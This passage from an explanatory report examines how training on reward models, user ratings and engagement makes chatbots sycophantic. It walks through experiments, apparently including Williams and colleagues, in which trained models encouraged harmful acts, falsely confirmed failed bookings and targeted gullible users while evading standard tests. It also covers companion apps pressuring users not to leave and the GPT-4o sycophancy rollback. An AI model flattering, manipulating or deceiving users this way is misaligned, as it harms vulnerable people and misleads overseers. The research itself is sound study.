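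Under strong optimisation, training can favour the type of response with the lower average reward, because $e^{s\,r}$ grows so fast with $r$ that a few very high scores outweigh the rest. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Corrections score half a point higher on average, and training at $s = 0.1$ makes agreement slightly less common. At $s = 1$, however, training raises agreement from 40% to 79% of responses. An investigator should therefore check the highest-scoring responses as well as the averages.

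The analysis above assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Actual training meets none of these conditions, and a chatbot may also earn reward in ways the analysis leaves out, so the formulas predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### Combining several rewards

When a developer combines several reward signals, the gap of the total is the weighted sum of the separate gaps:

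$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

An investigator who knows the weights can measure each signal separately and calculate the effect of changing a weight. Suppose the main reward deducts one point for agreement and a signal based on user ratings adds 0.8. The table shows the total reward for agreement at several weights on the ratings signal, and how often a model that starts at 40% agreement would then agree, with an optimisation strength of 1.

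| Weight on user ratings | Total reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 27% |
| 1.25 | 0 | 40% |
| 1.5 | +0.2 | 45% |

At a weight of 0.5, the total reward still favours correction, so training reduces agreement. Raising the weight to 1.5 makes the total favour agreement, so training increases it, even though neither signal has changed. A modest increase in one weight can therefore make the reward encourage sycophancy instead of discouraging it.

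In the row for 0.5, the model agrees 27% of the time, compared with 20% if it had been trained without the ratings. The developer could still truthfully report that its total reward penalised agreement and that the model became less sycophantic in training. Deciding whether the ratings were a design cause therefore requires a comparison with the same training without them, not with the reference model.

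The weights alone can be misleading if the signals use different scales. A weight of 0.1 on a score that runs from 0 to 100 can affect the total reward more than a weight of 0.9 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. An investigator therefore needs to know both each signal's weight and how widely its scores vary.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the effect of changing one weight at a time. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made all three of their models more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the weights on political arguments shifted the models' political lean but left harmfulness fairly stable. Each weight mostly changed the behaviour it was meant to change, so it is reasonable to ask a developer why it chose a particular value. Experiments that train models on end users' ratings test what those ratings reward in practice.

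### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken view. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

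The three reward models gave a higher average score to agreeing with the user's mistake than to correcting it on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar across the models, although they differed in design and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Wherever agreement scored higher, the reward model would have trained a chatbot to confirm the user's mistake.

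The team next tested whether the gap predicts how behaviour changes. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Raising $N$ increases the pressure towards high reward without any retraining, and the effect on agreement again takes the form of a covariance:

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. On prompts with a positive gap, sycophancy rose as $N$ grew. On prompts with a negative gap, it fell.

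Some of this match is unsurprising because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. The result is still informative because the gap was measured on responses that one model was told to write, whereas the behaviour was that of a different model answering without such instructions. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

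A difference in tone may account for part of the measured gap. Responses written to support the user may be warmer or more assertive than those written to correct, and the team did not control for length or strength of sentiment. There is evidence that tone can affect reward models' choices. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models and found that adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in picking it by an average of 22.6%. In the medication case, the developer could reduce the problem by pairing each applauding reply with a cautioning one of similar length, warmth and confidence.

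Better reward models reduce the bias but have not removed it. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where each model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the best model favoured it 24% of the time, and the worst, an older model that Shapira and colleagues also used, favoured it 63% of the time. A model that led a public ranking of reward models favoured it 31% of the time.

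Outsiders can run these tests only on public reward models, which are often much smaller than the private ones behind commercial chatbots. Developers can test the reward they used, as OpenAI did when it audited the reward for its "Nerdy" personality. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, published such a test of the reward model that helped train Claude 2. The model scored persuasive sycophantic answers above corrections without explanations for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers still scored higher 45% of the time.

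Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made the test model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's error, but Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' errors and slant feedback towards their tastes during its own reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so the reward could not have been its only source. The effect of a reward depends on the prompts and the training method, so an investigator who finds a positive gap still needs an ablation to show that the gap changed the released chatbot.

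As a simple alternative, the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then scored the responses. Best-of-N selection using these scores consistently produced less sycophantic responses. So by 2023, a developer could make a reward model less favourable to sycophancy without collecting new ratings.

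### Penalising agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues propose this corrected reward for prompts that contain a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

They calculate the smallest penalty $\lambda$ that prevents training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

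Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{s\,r}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ is its average over correcting ones. In the example with a one-point gap, $\lambda$ is one point, and agreement stays at 40% instead of rising to 64%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the reference model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model ordinary training would have produced. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of the reward's other effects, but it does not reduce agreement below the original 40%.

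The weak point is $A$, because the developer needs a detector of agreement that is reliable during training. The detector must recognise that the user's belief is false and that the response endorses it, and either can be hard to judge. For example, a reply can endorse the man's belief without stating that stopping is safe, by saying it is good to hear he feels well and not mentioning his doctor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that counts such omissions, and it matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. That is accurate enough for comparing chatbots, but training requires more accuracy, because agreeing responses that the detector misses go unpenalised, and optimisation will make them more common if they score well.

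Some detectors use the reward model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophancy in this activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They tested best-of-$N$ selection on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As $N$ grew, feedback became more slanted towards the user's opinion with the ordinary reward and less slanted with the penalty. They did not train a model on the corrected reward, and they warn that probes can be brittle. Fein and colleagues later removed the internal signal for agreement from reward models, but could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without making the models worse in another way, such as by reducing agreement with right answers.

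Penalties have since worked in trained models too. Gaebler and colleagues detected sycophancy by comparing a response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. After they added a penalty for sycophancy, all three of their models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it, even for kinds of text left out of training. They trained each model to imitate the best of a fixed set of responses, so it had little chance to learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

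Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to reduce the kind of sycophancy that Blank and colleagues had found in OLMo, where no single training example looks sycophantic. Methods that changed only the data or how the training objective treated answers failed. The team instead penalised the model for relying on its internal signal of agreement when it ranked one response above another. This reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the same preference data and without loss of general ability. After training, they had to refit their probe to read the signal reliably, so a developer who kept the old probe could misjudge the trained model.

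Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own penalty. No one has yet tested whether the smallest correction would preserve more of a chatbot's usefulness than a cruder one when used with an imperfect detector and a commercial reward model.

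## What training on user approval and engagement does in experiments

People who accuse a company of training its chatbot "for engagement" may mean that it used thumbs-up and similar ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, session length, or return rate, which is the share of users who come back on a later day. Training on one of these measures pushes every reply towards whatever raises it. Using the measure only to compare finished versions applies less pressure, because the company can pick only from the few versions it has built.

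### Which measures developers train on

There is plenty of public evidence of training on ratings and preferences. Reward models normally learn from side-by-side comparisons, and Han and colleagues trained on hearts that users left. Meta combined several measures for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on those rankings supplied the main reward.

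Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply. It used two of these predictions, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would write again within ten minutes, to help choose which replies the next version learned to imitate. Using the second prediction is a step towards training on session length, since a session lasts as long as the user keeps writing.

The public evidence on return rate concerns its use in choosing between options. Han and colleagues picked hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. When hearts were ten percentage points more common on a user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The team did not train on retention itself, and warned that very long-term signals can be much harder to model. Anderson, Kumar and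 colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this is because delayed feedback is sparse and noisy, so it is hard to tell which reply led to it, and training tends to follow immediate signals.

Choosing between versions can still have a large effect if a company does it often. Meta tested each new version of its characters in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions it released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. It then used people's conversations with each version to help train the next.

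### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early attempt to build a chatbot that keeps users coming back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes using millions of excerpts from the app's conversations to train reward models that predict whether a reply will keep the user chatting. The app then showed users the highest-scoring of four candidate replies, a method called best-of-N selection. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% without retraining the chatbot.

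In one test, Chai gave separate groups of new users chatbots with different reward models for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Return rate on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

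The reward model that predicted whether the user would keep chatting increased session length the most and return rate the least. A reward model that predicted the top rating of four stars changed conversation length by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. A company can therefore optimise for return rate while truthfully saying that it does not optimise for time spent. Chai reported how much people used the app but did not report on their wellbeing.

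### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the chatbot itself on ratings and looked for harm. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team then trained the model on those ratings before the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits this kind of data because it needs only single replies labelled good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs of replies.

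The team built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them, and the model learned a different harmful behaviour in each.

- In therapy-like conversations, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes advised them on how to do it.
- In booking assistance, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of making it, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.
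- In advice on a decision, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The starting model behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on decisions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training went on. KTO does not actively search for new behaviour, so the model must already have produced some slightly more encouraging replies by chance. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

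In that first version, every user gave gameable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations. The team therefore mixed two kinds of user. Most were described as independent and rewarded sound advice, while a minority came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them, encouraged them in their harmful plans and gave everyone else proper advice. The result held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. It also fits the theory of the reward gap, because the gap can be positive for one kind of user and negative for another.

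The man who wants to stop his medication could belong to such a minority. If he did, the chatbot would appear careful in a hundred test conversations with more sceptical users.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests published by Sharma and colleagues and a widely used test of toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable feedback often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users gave such feedback, there was no difference. The tests contained nothing like the cues that triggered the harmful replies. The researchers conclude that someone has to inspect replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

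Two remedies had mixed results. The first was to add publicly available safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples. This improved scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful encouragement in therapy-like conversations. A developer using this remedy could therefore sincerely report a safer model even though the harmful behaviour had hardly changed.

The second remedy was a filter in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and removed those it judged harmful. The team tried several versions, which often helped, though none was consistently best. In booking assistance, a filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. In the therapy-like and political settings, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but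 the model still learned plainly harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that got through.

The team also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never scored written reasoning. Asking a chatbot why it praised someone's plan is therefore a poor way to learn what caused the reply.

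### Would real users teach the same lesson?

No real people took part in that experiment, and real users might seldom reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do harm. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated users do not represent people in general. They also call the setting about decisions unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step went on to have a good experience. But they argue that the result needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful replies. Some people like to hear their views confirmed, many rate a reply before its consequences appear, and users cannot see a tool fail in the background.

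They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human annotators' feedback learned to convince the annotators that wrong answers were right. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, but it can learn a lot about a user, so user ratings should be easier to exploit.

The reply addresses how many users would have to give bad feedback, but not how much feedback they would give. The simulated users supplied ratings on demand. At Meta AI, about one message in a thousand received a heart, and hearts were only one of three rewards. The simulation cannot show whether a model could single out 2% of users from such sparse feedback.

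Han and colleagues' work is the closest follow-up with real users, and it produced a mild case of a model exploiting its reward. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so a model trained with too much weight on hearts began to close its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The team handled this by rebalancing the rewards. It also reported average safety scores, but an average can hide bad treatment of one user in fifty.

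### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

An app can also lengthen sessions by making it awkward to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer an AI friend or partner. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and among some of the longest conversations, more than half did.

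They then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional pressure, such as guilt about leaving early, hints that the user would miss something, or a description of the companion grabbing the user's arm. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained it. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, had none.

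De Freitas and colleagues link this pattern to revenue, because the five apps earn more when people stay longer. Six apps are too few to establish that link, and they also differ in their models, characters and prompts. Chai, which had publicly described selecting replies to lengthen conversations, had the lowest rate of the five, though it may have changed its system since 2023. The pleading might just as well have come from fiction in a companion's training text or from instructions for its character.

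The evidence for the effect on users is stronger, because the team tested it in a randomised experiment. 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, users stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The standardised effect sizes were 1.02 for time and 1.31 for messages, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The weakest tactic, a plea from a companion that claimed to exist only for the user, still raised the average stay to 42 seconds, an effect size of 0.38.

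People's answers afterwards suggested that they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not vary people's feelings directly. In a sample of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants restated that they were leaving.

An extra minute or so of chat is a slight harm at most. But in a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially if the companion had sounded needy or coercive. A company that chose its replies by session length alone could drive users away.

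### How sycophantic replies change people's judgement

The most direct evidence that sycophancy affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

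Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat. They were randomly assigned to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, or to one that disapproved.

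People who had chatted with the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 2.04 and 1.45 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those with a sycophantic model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

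Making the replies sound more like a machine did not weaken these effects, nor did telling people that an AI had written them. A developer who makes a chatbot less gushing may therefore leave in place the endorsement that causes the harm.

Random assignment makes this good evidence of causation, but only for short-term effects on judgements and intentions. The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Nobody could ethically assign people on psychiatric medication to a chatbot that praises them for stopping it, so the results apply to the man's case only by analogy.

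The participants also preferred the sycophantic model, which had misled them. In the live chat, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. If real users behave as these participants said they would, thumbs-up ratings and return rates would both favour sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the ratings.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

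These experiments covered one conversation each, whereas the worst reported cases developed over weeks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to study how the effects of repeated agreement accumulate. The simulated user starts out unsure about a question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and uses Bayes' rule to reason perfectly from the evidence she receives.

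In each round the user voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes an answer, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot has two relevant facts. With probability $\pi$ it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.

Each fact is weak evidence, because it points to the true answer only 60% of the time. A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial will multiply the odds of whichever answer a reply supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts from even odds and receives $n$ more replies for the false answer than for the true one, her odds become

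$$\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} = 1.5^{\,n}$$

With $n = 12$ the odds are about 130 to 1, so she is more than 99% sure of something false, which the team counted as a catastrophic spiral. Sycophancy makes such spirals more likely because a user who drifts towards the false answer voices it more often and so gets more support for it.

The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of $\pi$. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even at $\pi = 0.1$, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in one. A chatbot that made things up at random, whatever the user believed, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every level, so agreeing with users does harm beyond that of false statements alone.

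In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. If the user states the false answer, each of the two facts has a 40% chance of supporting it. An impartial chatbot would therefore support the false answer 40% of the time. A truthful chatbot that always picks the most agreeable fact would support it whenever at least one fact does, which is $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%, of the time, and the user would mistake its selection for a fair sample.

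Warning the simulated user about sycophancy had a similar result. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation, was misled less often but could still be misled.

These results show causation inside a model, but they don't measure how often real people spiral. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist spiralling. That seems too strong, because the simulated user hears only from the chatbot and never stops listening. A real person who stubbornly ignores the chatbot, or who mentions the idea to a sceptical friend, may resist better than the simulated user.

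### A month of ChatGPT use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

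The engaging voice is the closest the trial comes to testing engaging design, although the team created it with a system prompt, not training. People used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, people with the engaging voice scored slightly better than text users, with scores 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence and 0.03 points lower on a four-point scale of loneliness. These small differences are harder to interpret because the voice itself changed how long people talked, so comparing people who talked equally long partly undoes the randomisation.

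Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the team adjusted for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, because the team did not assign anyone to heavy use, and someone having a bad month may turn to a chatbot more often. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

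OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the Media Lab, acknowledges that the link with daily use is not causal. It also reports an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The vast majority showed no sign of emotional engagement, which was concentrated in a small group of heavy users. According to the post, averages across the platform may therefore not reveal effects on this group. The trial's participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, so its results are also weak evidence about heavy users, such as a man who has talked with a chatbot most evenings for two months.

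In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Participants valued being able to talk at any hour without judgement, but they also reported dependence and replies that always took their side. Some kept using chatbots despite knowing the risks, often because they could not afford a therapist or did not want to burden their friends. Interviews like these show how reliance develops but cannot show that a chatbot's training caused it. Harm is also harder to measure because some of these people would realistically have talked to nobody otherwise.

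### The missing experiment

No public experiment has followed a single product from training on an engagement reward to harm in its users. Combining the separate findings does not establish that link either. For example, Cheng and colleagues matched their sycophantic model to commercial chatbots, but no one outside the companies knows how much of those chatbots' sycophancy comes from training on engagement.

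Watching users over time would not settle the matter either. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both.

A company could test how training on engagement affects users by randomly assigning them versions of one model that differ only in the weight on an engagement signal, then recording how they fare over several months. Meta's test of hearts had most of this design, including random assignment to three versions, but it was designed to measure how often users left hearts.

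Such a trial would not have to be unusually large. If a higher weight raised the share of users who abandon a prescribed treatment from 1% to 1.5%, a trial with about 7,700 users per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Chai's retention tests had at least 10,000 users in each group. Measuring the outcome would be harder. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what a user did, so the company would have to follow up with people after they close the app.

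## How a release decision let a sycophantic update through: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of a commercial chatbot becoming more sycophantic after its developer added user ratings to the reward. OpenAI published an account of what it had changed and why its checks missed the sycophancy, and reporters later interviewed people who had worked on the model. The update was not an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not measure harm to users.

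### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

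On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman announced that all free users were back on the old version and that paid users would follow, Fortune reported.

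Most users therefore had the update for less than five days. Someone whose problems with ChatGPT developed over the spring and summer of 2025 was mostly using other versions.

The system prompt may have made the problem worse. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, showed that the launch prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the conversation. He also quoted an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to training, and a prompt change can mask that cause but not remove it. OpenAI has not published tests comparing the updated model's behavior under the old and new prompts.

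### What changed in training

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to its training separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. The feedback adjustment added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

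OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish how much weight each reward signal had, so outsiders cannot tell whether the total reward favoured sycophancy or only discouraged it less than before. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

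In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) described a weakness of thumbs ratings. He observed that people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but that it is less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up, or why. He also quoted OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thought that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. In ChatGPT, the person who gives a thumbs rating is always the one who wrote the prompt.

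OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences before April, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, available from Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Unnamed people involved in the training said staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on tests of science or reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

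OpenAI has not published an ablation of the April update. The three named changes allow eight possible combinations, and training a model on each would show whether the thumbs signal could have caused the shift alone or only together with the others. The company may have had an easier test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its engineers had built many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, so it could have compared how sycophantic those versions were. They also write, without naming a source, that OpenAI's teams examined the recipe and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This diagnosis is more definite than OpenAI's public one, but the company has not released the analysis behind it.

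### Why the checks did not stop the update

The engineers narrowed their many versions down to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on small groups of users. Users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four unnamed employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

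The results of OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, including most of those for behaviour. The tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests the company ran before a launch measured it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as models that mirror the user and users who come to rely on a chatbot emotionally, but it had not made their work part of the launch process.

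This gap mattered more because of the order of the tests. OpenAI chose finalists by their intelligence and safety scores, so the finalists could still differ in sycophancy. It then asked users which version they liked.

The A/B test was a poor check on a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the test's measures included the same ratings. If those ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will flatter more and be rated well in the test. A useful check would have measured something the reward did not, such as whether replies were accurate or whether users later regretted acting on them.

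Averages from a small test are also a poor measure of how an update affects the people at greatest risk. In late 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 would include about 70 such users. Even if all 70 fared much worse with the new version, the group's average rating would barely change.

The last check was a hands-on trial by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

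Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three unnamed employees told them that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the people who approved the launch knew about the discussion, they overruled a more specific warning than OpenAI described. The channel's messages and the launch record would show what they knew, but neither is public.

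### Choosing a version as a form of optimisation

How often users return can shape a model even if the company never used return rate as a reward in training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an essay prompted by the April update, compares an A/B test to a step of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning keeps a change to the model if it improves the reward. A company that releases an update only if users return more often applies the same rule to the whole update, even if its engineers made the update for an unrelated reason.

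Choosing among several versions is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. Suppose a company tests $k$ versions and releases the one with the highest return rate. If return rate and sycophancy both follow a normal distribution across the versions, with correlation $\rho$, the chosen version's sycophancy will exceed the average by an expected

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of sycophancy across the versions and $m_k$ is the expected highest value among $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.16 when $k$ is five. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, choosing the best of five versions adds about 1.2 points of sycophancy. Five such choices in a row, each starting from the last winner, would add almost six points, though no engineer had tried to make the model more sycophantic at any stage.

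These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real correlation. If it were zero, selecting by return rate would leave sycophancy unchanged on average. If the four employees are right, HH is one example of a version that was more sycophantic and that users returned to more. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so small effects could have accumulated over several updates.

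Usage figures can also influence training by affecting which reward signals engineers choose. The Journal reported that OpenAI displayed GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards and praised it at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model described the gain in daily users as "a 'wow' bump". People who worked on the model said its success with users led engineers to keep training later updates on user signals, although some staff had warned that overusing those signals could make the model unsafe.

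When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back only one version, to GG, its internal name for the late March update, which it described as having "more balanced" behaviour. But Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered GG too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. GG may well have been much less sycophantic than HH, but OpenAI published no scores for either, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem remained in the version that hundreds of millions of people went on using.

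### Honest misjudgement or growth before safety

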